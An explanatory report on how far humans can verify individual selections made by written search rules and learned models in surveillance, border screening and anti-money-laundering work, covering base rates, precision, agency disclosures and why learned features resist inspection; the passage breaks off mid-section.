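# Human verification of individual decisions made by learned models in surveillance and data analysis

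## What does it mean to verify a single automated decision?

Police forces, intelligence agencies, border authorities and banks collect far more records than their staff can read, so they let computers choose which phone calls, messages, camera images, travellers or payments a person will look at. Verifying one such choice means establishing whether there were good grounds to pick out that particular record and whether the resulting suspicion is true, rather than how well the system performs on average. How far a human can do this depends on how the computer chooses. The older method uses a condition that somebody wrote down, such as a telephone number or a name on a watchlist. The newer method uses a program that learned its criteria from examples, and often the people who built it cannot state them.

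### One deposit, from collection to action

For example, a bank might receive a cash deposit of €9,400 into an account opened three weeks earlier. The deposit is an item, meaning one record, message, image, transaction or person that a system assesses. In the collection step, the bank records the amount, time, branch and account holder, and sends these to a government office that looks for money laundering. A program then selects some of the day's deposits. If it selects this one, the deposit becomes a hit, and an analyst examines it before anybody acts on it, which is called individual review. The last step is action, in which the office freezes the account, asks the bank for more documents, or closes the matter.

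If the program does not flag the deposit, normally nobody looks at it again, which makes the system's errors harder to count.

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence work as delegation in *ai and expertise*, an article on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service, which collects information and processes it in ways they cannot. Automated selection adds another delegation, because the analyst who examines information for a minister passes part of that work to a program. By reviewing an individual decision, the analyst takes back some of that work.

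A written search rule is a selection condition that people wrote down in advance. It may name a single phone number or combine several criteria, as rules for screening air passengers do. The office's rule might select every cash deposit between €9,000 and €10,000 into an account less than thirty days old, since people who launder cash sometimes keep deposits just under the amount at which a bank must file a report. Anyone with the bank record can confirm that the €9,400 deposit meets both conditions.

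A learned model is a program that gets its selection behaviour from example data. The office gathers, say, 200,000 old deposits that investigators marked as laundering or innocent. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the investigators' marks about as closely as the procedure can manage. Nobody writes conditions for selecting a deposit. The model's output depends instead on learned features, which are patterns that arose inside it during training. One feature might respond to round sums that customers pay in on weekday mornings at branches far from home, but many learned features can't be described in a sentence.

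The model gives each deposit a score, here a number between 0 and 1. The office sets a threshold, the value above which the program selects an item. With a threshold of 0.80, a deposit that scores 0.87 becomes a hit and one that scores 0.79 does not. A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of laundering only if somebody has checked, over many deposits, that about 87 in 100 of those with this score turn out to be laundering. People chose the threshold and can read it, even when they cannot understand how the model produced the score.

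### Data, reason and conclusion

An analyst who opens the hit can check the input data by going back to the slip, the branch or the customer. The bank may have typed €9,400 where the slip had €940, or merged two customers who share a name. The check is much the same whether a rule or a model made the selection, but it can take far longer for a model, which may use several hundred fields where the rule uses two.

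Checking the reason for the selection is a separate task with two parts. The first is judging whether the reason is sound, for example whether a deposit just under the reporting threshold, into a new account, is a decent ground for suspicion. The second is checking whether the rule applies to this deposit, given that the account is 21 days old and the limit is thirty. With a written search rule, an analyst can debate soundness with a colleague and check application quickly. A learned model initially gives only a score, so the analyst has no stated reason to assess.

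The analyst can also check the conclusion, in this case that the money comes from crime. If a sales contract shows that the account holder sold a car, and the buyer withdrew the same sum, the analyst can dismiss the suspicion without examining the rule or the model. If the holder instead has no income and six other new accounts with similar deposits, the analyst has independent grounds, meaning facts about the item that justify action without relying on the model's output.

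A decision can pass one of these checks and fail another. The data can be accurate, the rule sensible and its application correct, but the conclusion is still wrong if the man's deposit came from selling a car. A model can also reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. Suppose it gave the deposit a high score because of the account holder's postcode, and the holder happens to be a launderer. A reviewer who checks only the conclusion will mark the decision as correct, and the model will keep giving high scores to the holder's neighbours.

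Learned models make it harder to check the reason for a decision and the conclusion itself. Bad data are also a serious problem, but an old one with old remedies. With a learned model, the reviewer may be unable to learn the reason and so can only check the conclusion. Sometimes the conclusion is hard to check too. It may concern what a person intends to do next month, or what two people mean by an odd phrase in a message, and no document such as a sales contract will settle it. Where the law requires a human to review each hit, the value of that review depends heavily on which of these checks the reviewer can carry out.

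### How many hits are correct

Each of the program's decisions has one of four possible outcomes. A relevant item is a true positive if the program selects it and a false negative if it doesn't. An irrelevant item is a false positive if the program selects it and a true negative if it doesn't. "Relevant" means whatever the system exists to find, which in the office's case is laundering.

These counts give four ratios. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system selects. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant. The base rate is the share of all assessed items that are relevant. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant items that the system selects. Readers easily confuse this rate with the share of selected items that are irrelevant, but the two can differ by a factor of a thousand.

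Take an agency that runs a model over 10 million records, of which 100 are relevant. The model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. The outcomes, with the large figures rounded, are these:

| | Selected | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Not relevant | 10,000 false positives | 9,989,900 true negatives | 9,999,900 |
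| Total | 10,090 hits | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,090 hits, 90 are correct. Precision is about 0.9%, and 10 relevant records have gone by unnoticed. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the fraction of all records that are correct hits, and the denominator adds the fraction that are false hits. The total number of records cancels out, so the result depends only on the three rates. With the figures above, the result is (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009.

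The low precision is due almost entirely to the low base rate. With the same error rates, the model would produce 90 correct hits and about 10 false ones from 10,000 records of which 100 were relevant, a precision of 90%. Precision therefore depends on the population as well as the model. A figure from a test set in which one record in a hundred was relevant is almost no guide to precision in a live system in which one in a hundred thousand is. Overall accuracy, the share of all records sorted correctly, is even less useful. It is 99.9% in the 10-million-record example, but a program that never selected anything would reach 99.999%.

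A hit is still useful. Before the selection, a record had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being relevant; after it, the chance is about 1 in 112. That increase is large enough to justify looking at the record. It is a very poor reason to freeze an account or detain a traveller, because the agency would be wrong about 111 times for each time it was right. The case for individual review rests on this difference between the evidence needed to look at a record and the evidence needed to act on it.

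At five minutes a hit, reviewing 10,090 hits would take one analyst about 840 hours, or 21 forty-hour weeks. An agency can shorten the queue by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more relevant records. If a higher threshold reduced the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 60%, the analyst would have 1,060 hits to review, of which 60 would be correct, and the system would miss 40 relevant records. Precision would still be under 6%. For half the hits to be correct at the original recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, less than a hundredth of its original value.

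Reviewing hits, however carefully, cannot reveal false negatives. The 10 missed records are among nearly ten million others that no reviewer opened, so an analyst may verify every hit correctly and still not know the system's recall.

### What agencies have disclosed

Intelligence agencies have begun to discuss their use of learned models publicly, mostly in general terms. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects the year before. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he promised AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis platforms that would draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, help with triage and flag trends for analysts to examine further. One learned model may therefore select an item, and a language model, which is a learned model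 that produces text, may write the summary that the reviewer reads. An analyst who reads only that summary has not yet checked the item itself.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says there was no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which draws on Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". Government Executive reported only that AI generated it. To assess human verification, one would need to know the report's subject, its source material and whether an analyst checked the report against that material, but none of these accounts includes that information. Ellis insisted that humans would still make the important decisions.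 CIA Director John Ratcliffe has been blunter about the pace of adoption. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because there isn't one.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance agency, wants AI to help its analysts sift large stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster" (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Axios, citing two sources, reported that the NSA already uses Anthropic's language model Mythos Preview. The Decoder's article on that report, *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, does not specify the purpose. In Britain, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ spoke in its 2026 annual lecture of using advanced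 AI to translate languages and "find needles in haystacks faster than ever", the trade outlet Professional Security reported. The needles are relevant items that make up a very small share of the data. Faster searches help, but a system's precision determines what share of the items it flags for analysts are relevant.

Horsley (2026), *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, is the public summary of a classified review of the two agencies by New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The review found that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs for decisions. They used it to speed up slow work, such as "triaging large, complex or unstructured data for further human analysis". Horsley's impression was that both agencies understood the need for a human to verify its outputs.

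This is more reassuring about the actions agencies take than about how items are selected for human review. Triage determines which items a human will see, so for an item ranked at the bottom it is in practice the final decision, even though nobody would record it as one. The summary contains no precision, recall or error rate for any tool, and Horsley omits technical details because of a duty to protect the agencies' methods. Horsley also found guidance on AI scattered across the agencies' document systems, and called for one authoritative, up-to-date source of information on each tool.

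British oversight was at an earlier stage in 2024. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) authorises and inspects the use of covert powers by some 600 public authorities. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists those authorities' growing use of AI among the office's new challenges, at a time of shrinking resources. In 2024 IPCO worked out which uses of AI fall within its oversight, and its inspectors now apply a framework to identify them.

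Outsiders have to guess how British agencies use AI. The campaign group Privacy International tried to work it out from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that AI can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets. A companion report with nearly the same title, *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, adds summarisation, translation and profiling to the likely uses. The companion report states that where public information ran out, the group relied on assumptions based on other countries' practice and on what available AI tools can do. The list is therefore a reasonable guess at what British agencies could be doing with learned models, but weak evidence that they use one for any particular selection.

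## What can a human check when a written search rule makes the selection, and what do such rules miss?

In bulk interception, an agency taps cables that carry many people's communications and keeps the small part it wants. Britain's GCHQ has long used written search rules to select that part. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) published an unusually full account of how GCHQ does this, though asterisks replace most of the numbers. A person could repeat the central step of the selection by hand.

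### Selectors

The core of the internet at that time consisted of about 100,000 bearers, which are separate channels inside fibre-optic cables. GCHQ accessed a small percentage of them, choosing those whose traffic seemed most likely to yield intelligence. As messages passed along a chosen bearer, a computer compared them with a list of selectors, which are identifiers, such as email addresses or telephone numbers, each linked to a particular target. It kept every communication that matched and discarded the rest. The Committee calls these identifiers "simple selectors", and British officials also refer to the "strong selector process".

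The comparison takes no judgement. If the list contains the number 07700 900123 and somebody calls from that number, the call is a hit, and a reviewer can confirm this by comparing the two numbers. The match can mislead in only a few ways. An analyst may have mistyped a digit, or the number may have passed from the target to a stranger.

The reviewer can also ask why the number is on the list. For targeted interception, aimed at a named person or a single set of premises, the law then in force required a written answer. The warrant had to list its selectors in a schedule, and adding one took a formal amendment. When the security service MI5 applied for a warrant, it had to explain how it had identified the communications it wanted, why less intrusive means would not do, and how far the interception would intrude on other people. A minister then signed or refused the warrant. Nine public bodies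 obtained 2,757 new warrants of this kind in 2013. GCHQ's bulk list worked under a broader type of warrant without such a schedule, but there too an authority can, in principle, read a selector and the grounds for it before any computer applies it.

Analysts can tell little about what is in a message from a correct match, since a suspect's telephone also carries calls to a dentist and a sister. According to the Committee, analysts never looked at the vast majority of what the selectors collected, because there was too much of it even from known targets. They sorted the material and opened what seemed most useful. That choice depends on an analyst's experience and is harder to repeat than a comparison of two numbers.

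GCHQ's other main process covered a smaller set of bearers and used more complicated criteria, with three or four elements. Selection rules discarded most of the traffic, and automated searches then produced a list from what remained. An analyst saw the list as a table, like a page of search results, and decided from the entries which items to open. Analysts could not search freely through the rest.

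The Committee observed that combining criteria makes a false positive much less likely. Many people mention a certain town in a message and many use a certain app, but few do both on the same day. However, each further required condition can only remove hits, and some of the hits it removes will be relevant.

Selectors miss anyone whose identifiers the agency does not have. A suspect who buys a new phone drops out of the collection until somebody learns the new number. The Committee cited this limit in its case for bulk interception, arguing that targeted techniques work only on known threats. But the simple selectors that GCHQ applied in bulk also related to known targets. GCHQ could discover a stranger mainly through its complex searches, and then only if the stranger's messages met criteria that somebody had thought to write.

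### Keywords and names

A keyword search looks for words where a selector looks for an identifier. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review* about American surveillance, describes the lexical index on which traditional search engines rely. The index has a list of terms and, for each term, a list of every document that contains it. Take three messages:

1. "The boat leaves Friday."
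2. "Send the money before Friday."
3. "The vessel sails at the end of the week."

The entry for "boat" lists message 1, and the entry for "Friday" lists messages 1 and 2. A search for messages with both words returns message 1, the only one on both lists. A reviewer can open the message and point to both words.

Message 3 may well concern the same trip, but it contains neither word, so the search misses it. The search would also miss a message with a spelling mistake, a foreign language or an agreed code word in place of those words. The analyst can add "vessel", "ship" and "ferry" to the search, but they can only add variants they think of, and each extra word also brings in messages about holidays.

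Search engines that use language models avoid this problem by comparing meanings. The model turns the query and each document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the engine retrieves the documents whose numbers are close to the query's. A search for a boat on Friday could well return message 3. A reviewer can read the message and judge whether it matters, but has no matching word to confirm, only a similarity value that the model computed from learned features.

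The *Texas Law Review* note infers from heavily redacted documents that the CIA has a tool of roughly this kind for communications collected under Section 702, the US law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad through American companies. The inference is plausible, though it relies on an analogy with commercial search engines. Those engines often run both kinds of search at once and merge the results, and they now use learned models at every stage, including ranking. An analyst may therefore be able to confirm that a message contains the keyword but not to find out why it ranked third rather than three-thousandth.

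Watchlist matching compares a record with entries about wanted persons or stolen documents. When the system compares passport numbers, a reviewer can check the match as easily as with a telephone number. Names are harder to check because one person's name may have several spellings and many people share a name. If a Jan Kowalski is on the list and someone with that name books a flight, the system applies the rule correctly by flagging him, but he may be the wrong man. The reviewer can usually find out by comparing dates of birth. A system that accepts near matches, to avoid missing a wanted person because of a typing error, will produce more of these cases.

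### A passenger rule with three conditions

Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, with the itinerary, contact details, form of payment and baggage. In EU countries, a national passenger information unit compares these records with watchlists and with what EU law calls pre-determined criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of how the law was working, gives examples of these criteria, including payment in cash, last-minute booking, and routes longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. Several criteria together form a profile.

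Suppose a unit writes a rule that selects any passenger who has a one-way ticket, paid in cash and booked within 24 hours of departure. One booking looks like this:

| Condition | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ticket | Warsaw to Toronto, no return flight | Met |
| Payment in cash | Cash, at the airline's airport desk | Met |
| Booked within 24 hours of departure | Booked 3 March at 18:40, departs 4 March at 09:15 | Met, with 14 hours 35 minutes between |

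The passenger matches the rule, and a reviewer can check the three conditions in about a minute. The reviewer can also ask whether the record is true, which is worth doing because airlines do not verify what passengers tell them. A woman who bought her return flight from another airline will appear in this record to have no return flight.

An authority can examine the rule before anyone uses it. It can ask what cash has to do with smuggling, count how many of last year's passengers would have matched, and refuse permission if the number is too high. Some countries have similar checks. The European Commission describes one practice in which units must document how they designed their rules and test them on historical data, to reject any that produce matches outside the law's purposes. In many units, a data protection officer helps develop the criteria and reviews them regularly.

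An auditor can later run the same rule on the same record and get the same hit. To do so, the auditor needs the version of the rule that was in force and the record as it then stood, because a passenger who later adds a return flight no longer matches. EU law requires units to keep logs of their processing for five years, but after six months they must mask names, contact details and payment information. After eight months, an auditor can still see the itinerary and the booking date, but needs the unmasked record to confirm the cash payment, and the law sets conditions on access to that record.

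An auditor who reruns the written rule and gets the same hit knows exactly which three facts produced it. Many learned models also give the same output for the same input, but the auditor learns from a repeated score only that nobody has changed the model or the data.

The passenger can make none of these checks, because Finnish law keeps the detailed functioning of the software secret (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*). Only people whom the authority allows to read a written rule can scrutinize it.

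### A correct application of a poor rule

A man flying to his father's funeral also meets the three conditions if he booked the night before, does not know when he will return, and has no bank card. The computer applies the rule correctly when it selects him. The fault is in the assumption that people who meet the conditions are likely to be criminals.

Someone writing a rule like this can easily overrate it. Suppose 10% of innocent passengers have one-way tickets, 2% pay cash and 5% book on the last day. If these habits were unrelated, the share who met all three conditions would be 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 100 in a million. But people who travel in an emergency tend to do several of these things together, so the true number might be 1,000 in a million. The rule's writer would find this out only by running the rule on past bookings.

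If there are also 20 smugglers per million passengers and 8 of them meet the conditions, 100 innocent matches would give a precision of 8 in 108, or about 7%. With 1,000 innocent matches, precision would be 8 in 1,008, or under 1%. Recall is 40% in both cases, because the other 12 smugglers paid by card or bought a return ticket. A reviewer who checks only whether the conditions are met will approve all 1,008 hits, because the rule was applied correctly each time.

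The rule will miss some smugglers because their records are incomplete. According to the Commission, travel agencies and tour operators make up to half of flight reservations in some EU countries, and they usually give the airline little more than the passenger's name. The payment field in those records is often empty, so a rule that looks for cash payments may miss a smuggler who booked through an agency, even one who didn't know about the rule.

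Criteria also go out of date because, as the Commission notes, smugglers change their routes and units have to notice and adapt. In one case the Commission describes, officers found four kilograms of heroin on a passenger unknown to the police, whose booking matched criteria that a unit had written after arresting other smugglers. Written rules can therefore find people the police don't know, but only if they travel like people the police have already caught. A learned model trained on the same arrests would start with the same bias towards familiar methods.

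A neutrally worded rule can have an unfair effect that is hard to see. EU law forbids criteria that refer to ethnic origin or religion, and the units' systems block or delete such data, but a condition about paying in cash could still mainly affect migrants without bank accounts. Deleting the data helps protect passengers from discriminatory rules, but it also prevents auditors from counting how often a rule selects each group.

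### How many flagged passengers the reviewers cleared

EU law requires a person to review every automated match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The Commission reports how many matches passed that review, as shares of all passengers whose data the units had collected. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Year | Flagged by computer | Passed on after review | Flagged but not passed on | Share of flagged passengers not passed on |
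|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.21% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 0.48% | 81% |

For every million passengers in 2019, the computers flagged 5,900 and the reviewers passed 1,100 of them on. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the passenger data law largely because of the human review. It summarised the Commission's figures as showing that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved incorrect. That fits 2018, but for 2019 the Commission's percentages give slightly more than four out of five, which rounding does not explain. The gap is small, and most matches proved incorrect in both years.

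The figures are weaker evidence about profiles than they seem, because they mix matches against criteria with matches against databases of wanted persons, and in 2020 some countries had barely begun to use criteria. The Commission also warns that the national statistics are "not fully standardised" and mentions that some units do not forward hits for offences outside the scope of the law. A reviewer may therefore have dropped a match even though the computer had identified the right person, so "incorrect" is too strong a word for some of these cases.

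German figures count database matches separately. According to a paper of the German parliament (Bundestag), 424.3 million passenger records were transmitted in 2022. Comparison with police databases produced 441,608 technical hits, of which 87,845 went to the border authorities after a manual check. Reviewers dropped the other 353,763, or 80%. This is about the same share as in the EU figures, although comparing a booking with a police file is among the simplest rules and involves no profile of suspicious travel.

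The German system has grown since then. In 2024 it processed almost 548 million records about 153.7 million passengers, according to heise online's *BKA*, a news report on the Federal Criminal Police Office. One passenger can have several records, so a rate per record is not a rate per person. The report's headline gives 1,525 arrests, or about one for every 100,000 passengers. Arrests undercount the useful hits, since a match can also lead to a covert check, an open search or a refusal of entry. Another Bundestag paper puts the system's needs at 217.3 posts, plus €9.5 million for material costs.

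Wernick and colleagues point out that hits that reviewers pass on may still be false positives, and that the court never defined a true positive. They also cite an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. In the Commission's figures for 2019, the share of passengers whom computers flagged and reviewers then dropped was nearly five times the estimate's error rate of about 0.1%.

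In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), Jesper Lund and Chloé Berthélémy of the European digital rights network EDRi argue that such an error rate is ample proof that the automated analysis is unsuitable, and they criticise the court for setting no standard of precision. The demand for a standard is reasonable, but the error rate alone does not show whether the system is suitable. When very few passengers are criminals, even a good rule will mostly select innocent people, and a rule that narrows a million passengers to 5,900 is still of some use. One would also need to know how much the review burdened the 4,800 people it cleared and how many criminals the rules missed. The minimum statistics that EU law requires cover the number of passengers and the number identified for further examination, so they answer neither question.

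### What keyword searches miss in legal cases

Lawsuits show more clearly what a search misses. Each side has to find the relevant documents in its own files, and researchers can read a sample of the documents that the search did not return. David Blair and M. E. Maron did this in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). Lawyers and their assistants had searched the documents of a large corporate lawsuit by keyword and missed most of the relevant ones, though they believed they had found most of them.

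Most of the retrieved documents were relevant, so somebody who reviewed only the hits would have concluded that the search worked well. But it missed other relevant documents because people who write about the same event use words that a searcher does not foresee. An engineer may write about "the accident", while a manager with a lawsuit in mind may write about "the matter we discussed on Tuesday".

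With a learned classifier, no one has to predict which words the relevant documents will contain. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model trained on those marks scores the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011), compared such methods with people who read every document. On average, the computer-assisted teams found more of the relevant documents and selected far fewer irrelevant ones, and they had to read only a small part of the collection.

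Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison does not fully support the common view that learned models beat written rules. It measured the programs against human readers, whereas Blair and Maron had studied keyword search on different documents with different questions. Only one of the two successful teams relied on a learned model, while the other used rules that specialists had written and refined over many rounds. Carefully written rules can evidently do far better than a lawyer's first list of keywords, though they take much expert labour.

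The results also apply only partly to surveillance. Relevant documents are usually much more common in a company's files on a dispute than terrorists are among air passengers, so high precision is easier to reach when searching the files. Smugglers may well choose their words to evade a search, which most employees writing memos do not do.

Language models make the two methods harder to tell apart. A lawyer can now describe in ordinary English what counts as relevant and have a model judge each document against the description. A judge or opponent can read and criticise the description as they would a written search rule, but they can't check its application as easily. The passenger rule was easy to check because two people could apply "booked within 24 hours of departure" and get the same answer. Applying "discusses the safety of the brakes" takes interpretation, which happens inside the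 model.

### Known and unknown images

The choice between rules and models is especially clear in the search for images of child sexual abuse. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files give identical strings. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes from images that people have examined and classified as abuse. A company that stores photographs can compute a hash for each upload and check whether it is on the list, much as GCHQ looks for a telephone number.

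Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so the program misses resized copies. A perceptual hash summarises what the picture looks like, and the program treats two images as the same if their hashes differ by no more than a set amount. It therefore matches many altered copies and, occasionally, an unrelated picture. With either hash, a reviewer who has access to the original can compare the two images side by side. The list is the weak point, because if somebody has entered a harmless family photograph by mistake, every copy of it will match perfectly.

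A new photograph is not on any hash list, but a classifier trained on earlier images can still select it. The reviewer then has no listed original to compare it with and no stated reason for the score. Looking at the picture settles the matter in many cases, though it does not help much when the person shown could be seventeen or nineteen. Images are still easier to check than most surveillance material, where the suspicion may concern a plan or a relationship that no single item shows.

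Suppose a million uploads include 100 abuse images, of which 60 are exact copies of listed files and 40 are new. Hash matching finds the 60 and, if the list is accurate, nothing else. If a classifier then selects 32 of the 40 new images and wrongly selects 0.1% of the harmless ones, recall rises from 60% to 92%. But reviewers then also have to look at about 1,000 innocent photographs, and precision falls from 100% to about 8%. The company or the police may accept this to find the 32 extra images, especially if a new image points to a child whom somebody is still abusing. The owners of the 1,000 photographs lose some of their privacy, and some of those photographs will show their own children in the bath.

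The two methods can also be used in sequence. Once a reviewer has confirmed one of the 32 images, its hash can be added to the list. The next copy will then match that hash, and anyone with access to the list can check the match.

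## Why can a reviewer not check learned features in the same way?

A reviewer can often tell from a photograph whether a classifier was right to select it, but not why the score was high. With the passenger rule, a reviewer could check three conditions. A learned model has learned features instead, and secrecy is not the only obstacle to checking them. An agency that owns the model can print every number in it and repeat the whole calculation, but a reviewer will usually find nothing in the printout to recognise as a reason or compare with the facts of a case.

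### How training produces a feature and a score

Suppose the money-laundering office's model has only two inputs. Let x1 be 1 if the customer paid in the cash far from home and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 if the customer is a travelling market trader. The simplest learned model gives each input a weight, adds the weighted inputs to a constant b, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

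score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2

Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Say w1 is 0.2, w2 is −0.1 and b is 0. The first example is a deposit that investigators marked as laundering. It was made far from home by someone who is not a trader. Its total is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55. The mark counts as 1, so the score is 0.45 too low. The training procedure adds part of this error, here half, to the constant and to the weight of each input that was 1. That brings b to about 0.23 and w1 to about 0.43, and the same deposit would now score 0.66. For an innocent deposit, the procedure would subtract instead. It works through all 200,000 old deposits, usually several times.

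A reviewer could still read this model, because it has two weights and each belongs to a named fact. But the model is crude, because a positive w1 raises the score of anyone who pays in money far from home, including a travelling trader for whom this is normal.

Larger models put layers of units, also called neurons, between the inputs and the score. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before it, and typically passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training calculates how a small change to each weight in any layer would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds, the units respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. These combinations are the learned features, and they are in the model because they reduced the error on old deposits.

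Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defining a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. They treat the model's output as depending on a weighted sum of features. With correct answers coded as +1 and −1, a feature's usefulness is the average product of the correct answer and the feature's value. A feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the answer in 60% of cases has a usefulness of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Ordinary training rewards only this correlation, regardless of whether a person could see the pattern, name it or defend it.

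For the €9,400 deposit, a reviewer might find that feature 212 had a value of 2.1 and a weight of 0.8, so it added 1.68 to the total. The reviewer can check that multiplication. But to judge whether feature 212 is a reasonable ground for suspicion, the reviewer would have to know what it responds to, and normally no document records that.

### One unit, several patterns

A reviewer might feed in many items and note which ones raise the value of one unit. This sometimes works, but more often the resulting list makes little sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, program code and proper names, depending on context.

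One explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern a combination of units instead of a unit of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. The same arrangement can hold three patterns that occur in messages. Two units, which in this case may also take negative values, store them like this:

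| Present in the message | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Personal name | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| City name and date | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

To detect a date, the next layer multiplies the two values by the date's pair, −0.5 and 0.87, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. A message with only a date gives about 1. A message with only a city name or only a personal name gives a negative total, which becomes zero. The two units can therefore distinguish three patterns, as long as only one occurs at a time. If a message contains a city name and a date, the result for each is about half as large, and if it contains all three, they cancel out.

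Such collisions can persist through training when they are rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the typical case as having far more patterns than units, but far fewer patterns active at once than units. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare features are the natural candidates for sharing units. If that holds for surveillance models, patterns typical of a rare crime would be among the least likely to have a unit of their own.

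A reviewer who looks only at unit 1 and finds −0.5 can't tell a date from a personal name. Telling them apart takes both units' values, and in a real model the information may be spread over thousands of values. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons correspond to just one feature, though this seems rare in large language models. Researchers try to separate the mixed patterns with tools such as sparse autoencoders, but the results also need to be assessed.

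Reading one layer at a time does not avoid the problem either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image models trained on clean data with models trained on data that contained a misleading cue. The effect of the cue was spread throughout the network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers mostly by losing the features the model should have used.

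### An input's effect depends on the other inputs

Even if every input has a clear meaning, its contribution may not. Take the two facts about the deposit again, and suppose that training has produced this function:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

| Deposit | x1 | x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, near home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary customer, far from home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Travelling trader, near home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
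| Travelling trader, far from home | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The function makes some sense, because ordinary people deposit cash near home and travelling traders deposit it elsewhere, and the model selects anyone who does the opposite. But whether a deposit far from home is suspicious depends on whether the customer is a trader. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 changes the score by 1 − 2·x2, which is +1 for an ordinary customer and −1 for a trader.

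Averaging doesn't help much. If a share p of customers are traders, the average effect of x1 is 1 − 2p. In a town where 10% of customers are traders, paying in far from home raises the score by 0.8 on average. In a market town where 60% are, it lowers the score by 0.2. The model is the same in both towns, and neither average matches the effect for any individual customer. Attribution methods give each input one number for one decision, so they have to account somehow for effects that vary between customers.

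With two inputs, a reviewer can read the table, or the rule "exactly one of the two". Written rules can contain the same kind of interaction, but interactions become harder to check as the number of inputs grows. A model with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 44,850 pairs that might interact, and about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations of values. A person writing a rule picks a handful of these, whereas training can adjust the model's response to all of them at once.

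A network needs only two units to compute the function. The first computes x1 + x2, which is the number of facts that hold. The second computes x1 + x2 − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is active only when both facts hold. The score is the first unit minus twice the second. Neither unit stands for distance or for being a trader, so a reviewer would have to work out from the weights what each one represents.

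When a simpler cue also predicts the answer, a model may learn the cue before it learns the interaction. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a mathematical proof of such a case, for a model built on the same function, exclusive or (XOR).

### Patterns that people cannot see or would not accept

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from patterns that people cannot see. They chose a new category for each training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered each picture's pixels very slightly, until an ordinary trained network put it in the new category, and changed its label to match. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabeled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs.

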